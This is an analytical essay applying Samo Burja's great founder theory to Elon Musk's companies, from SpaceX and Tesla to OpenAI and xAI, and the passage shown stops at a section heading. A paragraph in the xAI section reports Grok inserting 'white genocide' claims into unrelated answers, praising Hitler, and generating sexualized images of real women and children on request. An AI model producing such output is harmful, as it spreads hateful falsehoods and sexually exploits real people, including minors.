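# Samo Burja on Elon Musk as a Founder, from SpaceX and Tesla to OpenAI and xAI

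## Burja's theory of founders and institutions

Samo Burja writes about institutions and is the founder and president of Bismarck Analysis, a consultancy that studies organizations and political risk for clients in North America and Europe. He is best known for great founder theory, the view that a small number of people who build working institutions drive history. Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX and runs the carmaker Tesla, is one of the living examples he cites most often.

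Burja works mostly outside universities. He publishes essays on his own site and in the magazine Palladium, and his firm publishes studies of companies and states in its newsletter, Bismarck Brief. He also gives running commentary on Live Players, a podcast named after one of his terms. A biography on The Jim Rutt Show lists fellowships at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technology. In The New Modality's *Tiny Interview*, he described his research as having "an eye to engineering and restoring" the structures that produce working institutions, so he means his theory as a guide to building such institutions as well as an account of the past. *Great Founder Theory* (Burja, 2018) is the fullest version of the theory. The manuscript circulated as a draft in August 2018 and in a newer version in 2020.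 Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja* (2020) discussed how founders make history through the institutions they create.

### A theory of history to act on

The manuscript opens with how journalists explained Barack Obama's 2008 election victory. They credited his campaign, George W. Bush's failures, or a slow shift in American attitudes. Burja argues that each explanation reveals a theory of history, meaning a general account of how things happen in the world. Someone who believes that great individuals make history will credit Obama and his staff, while a technological determinist will credit social media and the voters it mobilized. Most people never state their theory, and some profess one but act on another. They say that technology advances on its own, yet count on remarkable individuals to create the technology that will save the world.

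Burja thinks the choice matters in practice because people who believe individuals can shape events are more inclined to try. He wants a usable theory, and a complete one would contain too many causes to be usable. He therefore looks for the few causes with disproportionately large effects, and acknowledges that this assumes a power law, a distribution in which a handful of cases account for most of the total.

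Looking for a small number of very large causes is a reasonable working rule, but people who look for such causes tend to find them, and exceptional founders are an obvious candidate. Burja does set a standard by which his own theory can be judged. He writes that someone who explains an awkward case by borrowing from a rival theory never finds out whether the first theory was wrong.

### Why working institutions are rare

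Burja defines an institution as a zone of close coordination maintained by automated systems, such as rules and routines. Ministries, churches and companies all qualify. A functional institution does what it is nominally for. Burja thinks this is unusual, as he argues in *Functional Institutions are the Exception*, an essay he also made a chapter of the manuscript. He sees most institutions as imitations of the few that work. A new agency can copy an older one's job titles, forms and committees within months, but the older agency's staff also knew when to ignore the forms, and that judgment is much harder to copy because nobody wrote it down.

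Burja uses "social technology" to mean a designed way of coordinating people, such as a legal system or a method of awarding honors. He argues that somebody has to invent the complex ones. Bad firms go bankrupt and badly run states lose wars, but this competition can't evolve complex designs, because organizations have no equivalent of DNA. Natural selection can build something as intricate as an eye only because offspring inherit their parents' design almost without error, which lets small improvements accumulate over many generations. A successful company leaves no such copy of itself. Its former employees take only parts of its design with them, and its rivals see it only from the outside. In the essay *Great Founder Theory*, which shares the manuscript's title, Burja concludes that intricate social technologies are copied too inaccurately for complex adaptations to arise.

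Whether a design survives copying depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose a working design has fifty interdependent parts, and each has a 95 percent chance of being copied correctly. The chance that a copy has all fifty is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8 percent, and for a copy of a copy it is 0.6 percent. Selection then has very few intact copies to favor. If the chance for each part rises to 99.9 percent, a perfect copy becomes the normal result, with a probability of 95 percent.

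Burja treats the low figure as more or less a fact about organizations. A reader on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where Burja posted several of these essays, doubted that the figure was fixed. The reader suggested that some environments favor faithful copying far more than others, and that a hidden variable might be the common law, whose breakdown makes contracts riskier. Restaurant franchises support this view, since manuals and inspectors let a chain copy an organization thousands of times, though a simple one.

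Burja's argument about DNA also does not establish that complex institutions need great founders. If blind selection cannot assemble such an institution, deliberate design must, but many people could do that work over decades, each repairing the part they worked on. Burja also needs to show that the decisive designs come from one person or a very small group, and the evidence for that has to come from his historical cases.

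Other organizations imitate a functional institution, mostly badly. The wealth, order or knowledge it produces also sustains organizations that could not support themselves. A society can look healthy for a long time while a few institutions support the rest, and its members may have little idea which ones they are.

The carrying institutions depend in turn on what Burja calls a tradition of knowledge, a body of skill and understanding that people pass on in person. If people stop passing it on, an institution loses the ability but keeps its buildings, budgets and procedures. His example is the American space agency NASA under the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Von Braun had led the German V-2 missile program and brought many of its engineers with him to the United States, where they worked together for a quarter of a century before the Moon landing of 1969. He left NASA in 1972, and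 the last Apollo crew came home that December. NASA kept its name, its centers and a large staff, but nobody walked on the Moon again for at least the next fifty years.

This case illustrates a tradition of knowledge well, because the skill moved with a group of people who had trained one another. It is weaker evidence about founders. Von Braun directed the center that built the Saturn V rocket, but the administrator James Webb ran NASA as a whole through most of the 1960s and secured its funding from Congress. That funding explains a good deal by itself. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4 percent in the middle of the decade and had dropped to about 1 percent ten years later. An agency that lost either its knowledge or its budget would stop flying to the Moon, so one case is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

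### Players, power and succession

The other terms in the manuscript describe who can build or change an institution. A live player is a person or tightly coordinated group able to do things they have not done before. A dead player works from a script and cannot do new things. Burja argues that being live helps in both attack and defense. An opponent who knows a player's script can plan around it. He adds that a group must be tightly coordinated to do anything new, and must contain a living tradition of knowledge with at least one theorist, someone who understands why the methods work and can alter them.

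Burja's evidence consists of cases such as Russia, which he counts as live because its government did something new for modern Russia. He judges that Apple was live under Steve Jobs but not under his successor, Tim Cook, partly because he thinks Jobs knew how to handle the company's dealings with American intelligence agencies.

A live player still needs the means to act. Burja distinguishes owned power, which others cannot easily take away, from borrowed power, which others grant and can withdraw. A minister who serves at a president's pleasure has borrowed power, however large the ministry. A founder with a majority of the voting shares owns much of his power, as does an engineer whose skill no rival can replace. The support for this distinction is mostly conceptual and relies on readers recognizing that it sorts familiar situations well. It also yields the rough prediction that people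 with borrowed power will avoid upsetting those who granted it, and so will be less likely to attempt a thorough reform of an institution, which usually upsets someone.

The succession problem is the difficulty of handing an institution to someone with both the power and the skill to run it. An heir with skill but no power can see what needs changing but cannot order it, while one with power but no skill will either break what works or leave it alone and follow the script. Founders seldom face this difficulty themselves, because they acquired skill and power together while building the institution. Their successors usually get borrowed power, in the form of a title from a board or a parliament, and as much of the founder's understanding as the founder managed to teach.

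Burja's evidence is again the pattern of decline after a founder leaves, with Apple and NASA as the obvious examples. But rules and routines can carry an institution for years after the last person who understood them has left, so a failed succession may look successful for a decade or more. That is plausible, and it also makes the claim hard to refute, because continued success under an heir can always be attributed to momentum unless someone says in advance how long momentum lasts.

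### What the first readers objected to

Readers on LessWrong criticized both Burja's overall theory and its parts. One commenter on *Great Founder Theory* wrote that Burja seemed to have reinvented the great man theory of history, which most historians have abandoned. The commenter thought the emphasis on institutions helped, since it explains how one person's influence can outlast their life, but that it might only push the difficulty back a step. Some excellent organizations fit the theory. Admiral Hyman Rickover clearly shaped the Naval Reactors Branch he founded, which gave the US Navy its nuclear submarines. The theory seemed much more doubtful for Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, where the transistor was invented. If such a productive institution can arise without a dominant founder, then founders are only one source of functional institutions.

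Another reader asked about highly influential people who built nothing, and named the Buddha. Perhaps the credit belongs to the organizers who came later, as with Paul and the Christian church. A third answer in the thread credited both, since Christianity would not exist without Jesus and might have stayed minor without Paul. This is sensible, but it is a problem for Burja, because when the result depended on each of several people, calling one of them the founder is partly a choice about whom to focus on. The mathematicians Gauss and Gödel present a different difficulty, since they changed the world's knowledge by contributing to institutions that already existed.

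The theory also had a partial defender, who argued from accidents of birth. If Genghis Khan's parents had conceived an hour later, they would have had a different child. Even if some Mongol expansion was bound to happen, its course would have changed, along with the lives and descendants of everyone in its path. By the same reasoning, the twentieth century would have gone very differently without Hitler, while physicists would probably have discovered relativity without Einstein, a little later. This shows that individuals can matter a great deal, but it gives less support to the idea that they matter through rare skill at designing institutions, because on this argument an incompetent heir to the Mongol throne would have changed history just as much.

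Some critics complained about a lack of proof. Burja conceded that *Functional Institutions are the Exception* is "quite compressed" and told one critic that the works it links to, which contain the evidence, are necessary reading. The chapter takes up about six pages in the 2018 draft, which gives his point some support. A participant in the same discussion suggested, fairly, that a post need not be rigorous when it appears as long as someone could reasonably make it rigorous later.

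The essay on live players drew the most detailed criticism, much of it from a single reader. This reader complained that talk of players, attack and defense treats the world as a game, when most of what people do is neither attack nor defense. The word "dead" is also too strong, because someone who follows a script can still have great effects. Under Cook, for example, Apple became the first American company worth a trillion dollars in August 2018, the same month as Burja's draft. Originality is also surely a matter of degree, with no obvious line dividing people into two camps.

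The same critic found no evidence for the claim that new action requires tight coordination. When a loose group produces something new, observers tend to credit its members rather than the group, but the amount of original work matters more than who gets the credit, and a scattered community of researchers may produce more of it than a disciplined firm. The argument about traditions of knowledge seemed to rest on a shift of meaning. Even if anyone who does new things has a living tradition by definition, that tradition need not include a theorist, unless "theorist" comes to mean almost anybody. The critic called the claim about Apple and the intelligence agencies overconfident guesswork. The agencies may never have made onerous demands of the company before, or somebody other than Jobs may have been handling them.

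In the most interesting reply, another reader conceded that the division is crude but defended it. The reader argued that impact is very unequally distributed and that each gain in competence may bring a larger return than the one before, so there could be a fairly sharp step between live and dead. The reader guessed that sorting charitable programs into "plausibly effective" and "ineffective" captures around 90 percent of what matters, because the best are many times better than the average. The reader also recalled research on linear classifiers, formulas that sort cases by adding up weighted features, which did almost as well when every weight had to be plus or minus one. The comparison is loose, because errors from rough weights can cancel out across many features, whereas live or dead is a single judgment. The reader still wanted Burja to be clearer about how far the scheme was a toy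 model.

The critic accepted that impact is unequal but used the point against Burja. If a few agents account for most of the impact, only the very most original should count as live. In a hypothetical group of a thousand agents, ten have an impact of 1,000 each and the rest have an impact of 1. Counting only those ten as live explains all the variation in impact, while counting the top two hundred, including 190 ordinary agents, explains about 4 percent. Burja seems to use the broader definition in his own examples. He called Russia live for an action that was new only for modern Russia and that, the critic noted, many other countries had taken before.

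## SpaceX and Tesla as Burja's examples, 2018 to 2023

Musk's career was still unfolding when Burja used it as an example. On February 6, 2018, SpaceX first launched Falcon Heavy, then the most powerful rocket in service. A new rocket usually carries a block of concrete or steel on its first flight, because few customers will risk a satellite. Musk instead sent his own red Tesla Roadster, with a mannequin in a spacesuit at the wheel, into an orbit around the Sun that reaches beyond Mars. Two of the three boosters landed side by side in Florida, and the third missed its landing ship and hit the sea.

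### Honors for engineers

In the essay *How Elon Musk is Making Engineers Cool Again*, Burja argued that the launch of the car, besides serving as an advertisement and a rocket test, gave engineers status, which draws talent into engineering. Gifted students can usually choose among medicine, law, finance and engineering, and they lean toward work that other people admire. On this view, a spectacle that makes engineers look admirable helps companies such as SpaceX hire years later, when those students graduate.

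In the 2020 version of Burja's manuscript, the essay follows a chapter on honors, which he regards as a social technology. An honor takes almost nothing to make, but its value depends on the standing of whoever gives it and on how sparingly they do so, which is why only someone with standing like a king's can make a knight. By 2018 Musk had standing of this kind, since SpaceX had been landing and reusing its boosters while other companies threw theirs away. Honors usually come from states and academies, but Musk, a private founder, used some of his standing to honor his staff. Along with the car, the rocket carried a plaque engraved with the names of more than 6,000 SpaceX employees.

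Some evidence supports the effect on recruitment. By 2020, American engineering students ranked Tesla and SpaceX as the two most attractive employers in an annual survey by the research firm Universum. But those students had already chosen engineering, so the ranking shows only that Musk's companies could recruit well from the existing pool. That pool was also growing before the launch. American universities awarded roughly 75,000 bachelor's degrees in engineering in 2009 and more than 130,000 in 2018, and the 2018 graduates had chosen their subject years before the Roadster flew. A narrower version of Burja's claim is easier to defend, that Musk drew in engineers who might otherwise have worked on something other than rockets and cars.

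Admiration can start a career, as Burja describes, and inspiring it can cost far less than a rocket launch. Gwynne Shotwell, who became SpaceX's president in 2008, has often told how her mother took her as a teenager to a panel of women engineers. One speaker, partly because of her well-cut suit, impressed Shotwell so much that she decided to study mechanical engineering.

### Reasoning from batteries

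The August 2018 draft of *Great Founder Theory* has twelve chapters and includes neither the Musk essay nor the chapter on honors. Burja included both in the 2020 version, whose preface says he had added contemporary examples. The main ideas were already in place by then, so what SpaceX and Tesla did afterward is a slightly fairer test of the theory than the historical cases Burja had in mind when he devised it.

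Readers' notes on the theory sometimes list Musk as a live player, alongside Singapore, Dubai and Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell, without making clear which examples are Burja's own. Burja himself called Musk a live player on his podcast in November 2023, when he discussed him together with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Peter Thiel. Mollman (2023) reported the conversation for Fortune in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Peter Thiel each tick differently*. Burja now described live players as people who depart from convention, improvise and reason from first principles, meaning basic facts rather than custom. In the manuscript, the only test was whether a player could do new things. The newer description adds a claim about how such people think, and it fits Musk much better than the Russian state, one of Burja's earlier examples.

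Burja compared Altman, Thiel and Musk by how they respond to common wisdom. He said Altman would answer "Yes, and" and Thiel would answer "No, but", but he said of Musk, "I don't think Elon's even listening." He thought Musk recognizes what is popular and can work with it, but does not base his next move on it. Musk seems instead to follow something like a technology tree, the chart in a strategy game that shows which inventions make others possible. This would explain why he enters industries that other people consider hopeless, too crowded or too mature.

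Burja used Tesla as an example. He said that to make it succeed, a founder had to think about the energy potential of batteries rather than about car companies: "the batteries keep getting better, so logically eventually a car company would work." The two ways of thinking lead to opposite conclusions. An investor who studied car companies in 2004 would have noticed that no new American carmaker had lasted on a large scale since Chrysler, founded in 1925, while one who studied batteries would have asked when they would become cheap enough.

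The price of lithium-ion battery packs did fall quickly, from more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $137 in 2020, or roughly 19 percent a year, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. A long-range electric car needs about 75 kilowatt-hours, so its battery would have cost over $80,000 in 2010 and about $10,000 in 2020. Skill in building cars could not have offset the earlier cost in a family sedan, which is why Tesla began with an expensive sports car.

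Burja's remark explains why some electric car company would succeed, but not which one would. Fisker, another American maker of electric luxury cars, went bankrupt in 2013, and Tesla came within days of running out of money in December 2008. Musk was also not the only person with this insight. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning started Tesla in 2003, planning to power a sports car with the kind of cells found in laptops. Musk joined as the main investor in 2004 and became chief executive in 2008. The Chinese battery maker BYD bought a small car company in 2003, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla did.

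BYD fits great founder theory in one respect, because its founder, Wang Chuanfu, still runs it. But when people on two continents act on the same trend in the same year, the trend starts to look like the main cause. Burja's remark comes close to technological determinism, the rival theory of history that his manuscript warns believers in great individuals not to fall back on. He could reasonably reply that cheap batteries created an opening that only a few people could use. But that gives the founder a smaller role, which may amount to bringing the electric car forward by some years and deciding which company would profit.

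### What the companies achieved

SpaceX, which Musk founded in 2002, reached orbit in September 2008 after three failed attempts. It landed a booster after an orbital launch in December 2015, flew a used one in March 2017 and carried astronauts to the International Space Station in May 2020. Tesla made its first full-year profit in 2020. Both companies' growth shows in their yearly output, which for SpaceX is the number of Falcon rocket launches.

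| Year | Falcon launches | Tesla deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2 | about 2,650 (Model S) |
| 2018 | 21 | about 245,000 |
| 2022 | 61 | 1.31 million |
| 2023 | 96 | 1.81 million |
| 2024 | 134 | 1.79 million |
| 2025 | 165 | 1.64 million |

By Burja's standard, SpaceX is a functional institution, since it exists to put things into orbit and does so more often than any other organization. Its launch figures are better evidence of Musk's success with rockets than its June 2026 stock market listing, because SpaceX had absorbed his AI firm xAI a few months before the listing and investors were pricing both businesses.

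SpaceX's record looks more impressive when compared with that of Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. Bezos started Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded and had far more money, but the company first reached orbit in January 2025. It landed a booster after an orbital launch that November, almost ten years after SpaceX did. Wealth and a famous founder were not enough to produce a company like SpaceX, which supports Burja's view that working institutions are rare. The comparison also shows that a great founder in one industry can be slow in another.

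### NASA's money and Shotwell's contracts

NASA was an important early customer of SpaceX, though the usual story of the lone founder omits it. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX $278 million, in installments tied to milestones, to develop a way to carry cargo to the space station. In December 2008, when SpaceX had reached orbit only once and was nearly out of money, NASA ordered twelve cargo flights for $1.6 billion, an order without which the company might well have closed.

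Musk had also fought for the chance to compete. In 2004 SpaceX formally protested when NASA gave a contract to a rival, Kistler Aerospace, without a competition, and NASA withdrew the award. This challenge fits the observation in Saint-Martin's *Elon Musk* (2019) that Musk relies on traditional business strategies even though admirers hail him as a visionary.

NASA's contracts kept SpaceX alive, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because other companies received NASA money too. Kistler, under new owners, won a similar agreement in the 2006 round, but it failed to raise enough private capital and NASA ended the deal in 2007. Its replacement, Orbital Sciences, delivered cargo to the station but never built a reusable rocket. In 2011 NASA estimated that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by its own methods. SpaceX had spent about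 $300 million, and the difference came from how the company worked.

Burja's theory can easily accommodate this, since every founder draws resources from existing institutions. NASA's behavior is harder for him to explain. The agency is his example of an organization that lost a tradition of knowledge, yet it invented a way of buying spaceflight that it had not used before. It paid fixed sums for results instead of covering a contractor's costs, and it let the contractor own the design. By the manuscript's definition, this was the act of a live player, or at least of a live office inside a large organization. A full account of SpaceX would have to include the little-known officials who designed the program.

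Tom Mueller, who led the development of SpaceX's Merlin engine, came from the aerospace company TRW. The Merlin injects its propellants through a pintle, a central post that sprays them into each other. TRW had used the same principle in the engine that lowered Apollo astronauts onto the Moon. This supports Burja's idea that people carry knowledge from one institution to another. It also suggests that more of the Apollo tradition survived outside NASA than the story of decline after von Braun implies.

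Shotwell's role raises the question of who deserves credit for SpaceX's success. She joined in 2002 to sell launches on a rocket that had never flown, and as president she has run the daily business while Musk divided his time among several companies. Burja's theory can account for her, because a live player may be a tightly coordinated group. But if Musk, Shotwell and Mueller were the live player together, the company's success is evidence of the group's ability, and Burja needs a further reason to call one of them the great founder. Musk has a good claim because he supplied the money and the goal, hired the other two, and could overrule them, though this doesn't show that he would have succeeded without them.

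### Bad decisions and the system around them

The essayist Scott Alexander was also puzzled that someone who judges so badly in public is so often right about engineering and business. In a 2023 review of Ashlee Vance's biography, he noted that Musk has built the world's most advanced rockets and an enormous fortune, yet keeps making decisions that look foolish, such as starting needless fights with regulators, filing hopeless lawsuits, mistreating employees he needs and abandoning a famous brand name.

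Burja's podcast remark suggests that if Musk isn't listening to conventional opinion, he will ignore it when it is right about regulators as well as when it is wrong about electric cars. The protest against Kistler's contract and the hopeless lawsuits could come from the same habit. It is clearer at Tesla's factory, where Musk tried to automate production of the Model 3 sedan far beyond the industry's practice, and output fell badly behind schedule. In April 2018 he admitted that the excessive automation had been his mistake. Tesla then built an assembly line with more manual work in a large tent beside the factory, and reached its target of 5,000 cars a week at the end of June.

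Both the error and the recovery were unusual for a carmaker. But this kind of explanation fits any outcome, because good decisions can be credited to Musk's reasoning from first principles and bad ones blamed on his ignoring convention. To make the idea testable, Burja would have to say where this habit should help and where it should hurt. He could plausibly argue that it works best when physics gives quick, clear feedback, as when a rocket explodes, and worst when success depends on what other people think.

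Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the success of both companies. Musk has said that he gave each about a one-in-ten chance, so if the outcomes were independent, a founder with those odds would succeed at both one time in a hundred. Among thousands of such founders, some would probably do so, but very few people have staked a fortune on both rockets and cars. Luck may still have played a part, so the companies' survival is not enough to show that each of Musk's choices in 2008 was wise.

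The historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff go further in *Muskism* (2026), arguing that Musk is more useful to study as a system than as an individual. Their title recalls Fordism, scholars' name for the economic order of mass production and mass consumption associated with Henry Ford. On this view, a biography addresses the wrong question, because government contracts, investors willing to fund years of losses, and public hunger for a technological future all reward a figure like Musk and need explaining whatever his personal gifts.

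Burja could accept much of this, since he also thinks individuals matter through the systems they build. The disagreement is over what would have happened without Musk. BYD suggests that the system would have produced a giant electric car company anyway. But nobody else landed a booster from an orbital launch for almost ten years after SpaceX first did, although every competitor could see that it was possible and several governments would have paid for it. SpaceX is therefore much stronger evidence for great founder theory than Tesla.

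### Companies that depend on one man

Ford is also a warning about succession. His methods spread around the world, but his own company declined in his old age and was losing money heavily when his grandson took over in 1945. The grandson had the family's power but little experience, and he rebuilt the firm by hiring outside managers, including some from General Motors. Burja's theory describes the decline better than the recovery, because an heir without the founder's skill made up for it by hiring.

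At SpaceX, Musk's power was largely owned in Burja's sense. In the years before the listing, he held less than half of the shares but nearly four-fifths of the votes. Shotwell has the skill to run the company, but she borrows her authority from him. If he died, his votes would pass to people who might have none of her knowledge, and Burja's theory predicts trouble when power and skill separate. At Tesla, Musk has to win votes from other shareholders. In November 2025 they approved a pay plan that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company, but he can earn the last parts of it only if he helps plan his succession.

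*‘Founder as Victim, Founder as God’* (Ibled, 2025) discusses Musk and Thiel in terms of "the two bodies of the entrepreneur", a phrase that recalls a medieval doctrine about kings. Under that doctrine, a king had a natural body that died and a political body, the crown, that passed at once to his heir, so a kingdom could survive a weak or infant ruler. Tesla and SpaceX have a similar legal continuity, since a corporation outlives its chief executive, but investors and employees have placed much of their confidence in Musk himself.

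Musk's absences give a rough idea of what might happen without him. From late 2022 he gave much of his attention to other ventures and then to politics. Falcon launches more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, while Tesla's deliveries stopped growing in 2024 and fell in 2025. SpaceX had Shotwell and a mature rocket, while Tesla had no deputy of similar standing. The comparison is far from perfect, because Tesla also faced strong Chinese competitors and SpaceX had few rivals. Still, it fits the idea that a founder can step back from an institution once somebody else understands it.

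Burja would warn against taking too much comfort from the launch figures, because a company can run on routine for years. Falcon 9 could keep flying under any competent manager. Designing its much larger successor, Starship, has meant changing the vehicle after each failure and deciding which failures to accept, and Musk has been closely involved in those choices. The first rocket SpaceX begins without him will be a better test of its succession than the number of Falcons it launches.

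## OpenAI and xAI in Burja's terms, 2023 to 2026

Musk's main rivals in rockets and cars were old companies that changed slowly, but in artificial intelligence he has competed with people Burja rates as highly as Musk. Burja compared Musk with Sam Altman and Peter Thiel on his podcast in late November 2023 and called all three live players. Musk and Altman were then starting to compete with each other in AI. Earlier that month, Musk's new company, xAI, had announced its first chatbot, Grok, and OpenAI's board had fired Altman as chief executive and taken him back five days later.

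### Three attitudes to common wisdom

According to Burja, Musk hardly hears what other people think, while Altman listens closely, finds out "where the enthusiasm and energy lie" and asks whether he can push it further. Burja's example was Worldcoin. Altman co-founded it when cryptocurrencies were already popular, and gave it a grander purpose. Mollman explained that users let a metal orb scan their irises to prove they are people rather than bots, and receive tokens in return. The same system could later pay out a basic income if AI put many people out of work.

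Thiel starts by asking how the mainstream is wrong and what would correct it. Burja said Thiel is also good at noticing when most people are right for bad reasons. That can be as profitable as noticing when they are wrong, since people who back the right industry for the wrong reason may well pick the wrong company in it.

These sketches don't fit well with Burja's description of live players as people who step away from norms and reason from first principles. A man who says "Yes, and" to popular enthusiasm doesn't obviously do either. The three plainly share a record of success at new things, and Burja later came close to defining live players that way. In *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution* (2026), a podcast interview recorded the day before SpaceX's stock market listing, the host asked whether he identified live players by their strategic pivots. "Successful strategic pivots,"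 Burja answered. He said most new ideas are bad, so it is a strong signal when somebody keeps succeeding in "completely different domains".

On that basis he listed Musk, Altman and "someone at Anthropic", the AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started in 2021. He inferred that there was such a person from Anthropic's frequent adjustments, but did not say who it was. This is a little odd for a theory about individuals, though an outside analyst can often see only an organization's results.

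xAI is a good test because of the emphasis on different domains, and training language models is very different from landing boosters. Burja had also already called Musk a live player when Grok was only weeks old. But if success is part of what "live player" means, Burja could respond to a failure by withdrawing the label and keep his theory unchanged.

### Musk and the founding of OpenAI

All three men backed OpenAI when it was announced in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. The plan had begun to form that May. In the first email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost definitely no, and if so, it seemed good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the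 London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Burja's 2026 description of early OpenAI as "almost the anyone-but-Demis Hassabis alliance" fits the email well. He presented it as an alliance between Altman and Musk, so even in his account OpenAI did not have a single founder.

Musk brought money and recruits to OpenAI. Altman later admitted that Musk had been a magnet for talent in the early days (Fortune, 2023). Musk said he had given about $100 million, but OpenAI has put the figure below $45 million.

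OpenAI (2024) published a timeline of the break while Musk was suing the company, so it gives one side's case. By early 2017 the researchers had realized they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. That summer they and Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. In the fall Musk demanded a majority of the shares, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive, and he even registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The others refused. In Burja's terms, Musk wanted owned power, but his partners would offer him only borrowed power. Musk then argued for attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he considered the only way it could hope to rival Google, and he left the board in February 2018.

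Musk later complained that OpenAI was "effectively controlled" by Microsoft, its biggest investor (Mollman, 2023). Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both disputed this.

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and sued again in federal court in August. He argued that they had persuaded him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business. In February 2025, with the case pending, he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but the board rejected the offer. The case came to trial in 2026, and Musk testified. Some of the questions were about his own company. The Verge reported that he was asked about distillation, the practice of using one AI model to train another, which smaller laboratories sometimes use to imitate a larger competitor.

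The lawsuit is about what Altman and his colleagues promised Musk. Applying Burja's theory means asking instead who made OpenAI work, and the dates are evidence against Musk. He helped to start the laboratory and attract its first researchers, but it did its best-known work without him. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost five years after he left the board.

Altman's power was also hard to classify as simply owned or borrowed. He held no shares in OpenAI, and the board could dismiss him, as it did in November 2023, so formally he borrowed his power from the directors. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave with him, and the board reinstated him within days. He owned a good deal of his power in practice, because the directors could not take away the staff's loyalty.

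Burja pointed out that OpenAI was far from an obvious bet against Google in 2019 or 2020, as was Anthropic against OpenAI in 2024. Each newcomer went on to challenge a richer company, as a believer in founders would expect. But Burja also gave some of the credit to Silicon Valley, which was fairly good at funding new ideas and had enough people willing to join AI companies because they believed AI would transform the world.

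### The argument from hardware

In July 2025 Burja devoted a podcast episode to the claim that hardware is the way to win the AI race. This summary relies on the show notes on Play Podcasts' *"Live Players" with Samo Burja and Erik Torenberg*, so the wording may not be his. A company first needs capital to pay for machines that gather data, as social media, smartphones and self-driving cars were already doing before the AI boom. It then needs chips and data centers to turn the data into a model. According to the notes, being close to chip manufacturing is also an advantage, and Nvidia owes part of its dominance to its founder Jensen Huang's personal ties to the leaders of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

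The notes also include a proposal for the United States to put chip factories, data centers and AI laboratories in one place, so that fifteen-minute drives would replace fifteen-hour flights. The preferred site is a special industrial zone near San Francisco, and the second choice is Texas, near existing infrastructure such as Starbase, SpaceX's launch site.

The notes never mention Musk, but his companies match the list closely. He bought Twitter, now X, in 2022. Tesla has millions of camera-equipped cars on the road, and xAI runs some of the world's largest data centers. The main thing he lacks is a chip factory, so he still depends on Nvidia and its suppliers. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, makes a similar case about Musk. It argues that a developer with its own data, distribution and hardware can subsidize model development, win customers more cheaply and rely less on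 the big cloud companies.

One prediction in the notes is that automating physical work will probably take specialized companies, one for baristas and another for waiters, rather than general-purpose robots. This goes against Musk's plans for Tesla, which is building Optimus, a humanoid robot meant for general work.

By June 2026 Burja had widened the argument, treating AI as a surge in demand that would spread through energy, manufacturing and construction (Jaffee and Burja 2026, *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI*). In the interview before the SpaceX listing, he guessed that AI would need at least a hundred times as much computing power. Anthropic, as he sees it, instead believes in "a brain in a data center", meaning that existing machines may be nearly sufficient once the software improves and AI begins to discover better designs for itself. If Anthropic is right, owning the most hardware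 will be worth much less.

### What xAI built

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. *xAI (company)*, an encyclopedia article, lists eleven other co-founders, most of them from leading AI laboratories. That July he said the company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI and would try to understand the universe, as McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*.

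In 2024 xAI took over a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis and filled it with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, according to the newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, put the time at three months. Huang, who had sold xAI the chips, called the feat "superhuman", and few people in the industry disagreed. By early 2026 Colossus had spread to three buildings with about 770,000 chips, which drew roughly a gigawatt of power.

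xAI saved time by starting with an existing building and by bringing in its own gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Residents and environmental groups objected that it was running turbines without air permits, so part of the speed came from not waiting for permission. Burja counts this side of the work among Musk's strengths. He said that SpaceX, which had bought xAI by then, knows how to build data centers, and that Musk at least is very good at navigating regulation.

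Grok itself has done less well. xAI caught up quickly, and in July 2025 Musk called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world, better than almost all graduate students in all disciplines at once (Fortune, 2025). The claim had some basis, since Grok 4 led several difficult benchmarks at its release, but xAI could not hold a lead. In November 2025 Grok 4.1 reached first place on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, and Google's Gemini 3 displaced it a day later. By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Grok was also slow to find paying customers. In December 2024 xAI's revenue was running at about $100 million a year, while OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year.

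Grok also caused a series of scandals. In May 2025 it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to its instructions. In July, the day before Grok 4's launch, it praised Hitler on X. Around the start of 2026 it produced sexualized images of real women and of children at users' request, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. The hardware argument implies that X should have been an advantage, because it gave Grok live data and a large audience, but that audience also saw Grok's failures.

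By mid-February 2026, six of xAI's eleven co-founders had left. The Information's *Musk Restructures xAI Team Amid Senior Departures, SpaceX Merger* described the reorganization that followed. In March, Musk reportedly wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

Burja says that people circulate among AI companies all the time, so that "company secrets at most become industry secrets". If so, xAI could have replaced the senior researchers it lost with others who knew the same methods, and its weakness was more likely management than the loss of what Burja calls a tradition of knowledge. Management here includes choosing which experiments to run and keeping good researchers. Anthropic still had all seven of its co-founders when xAI had lost more than half of its own.

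### The merger and the lease

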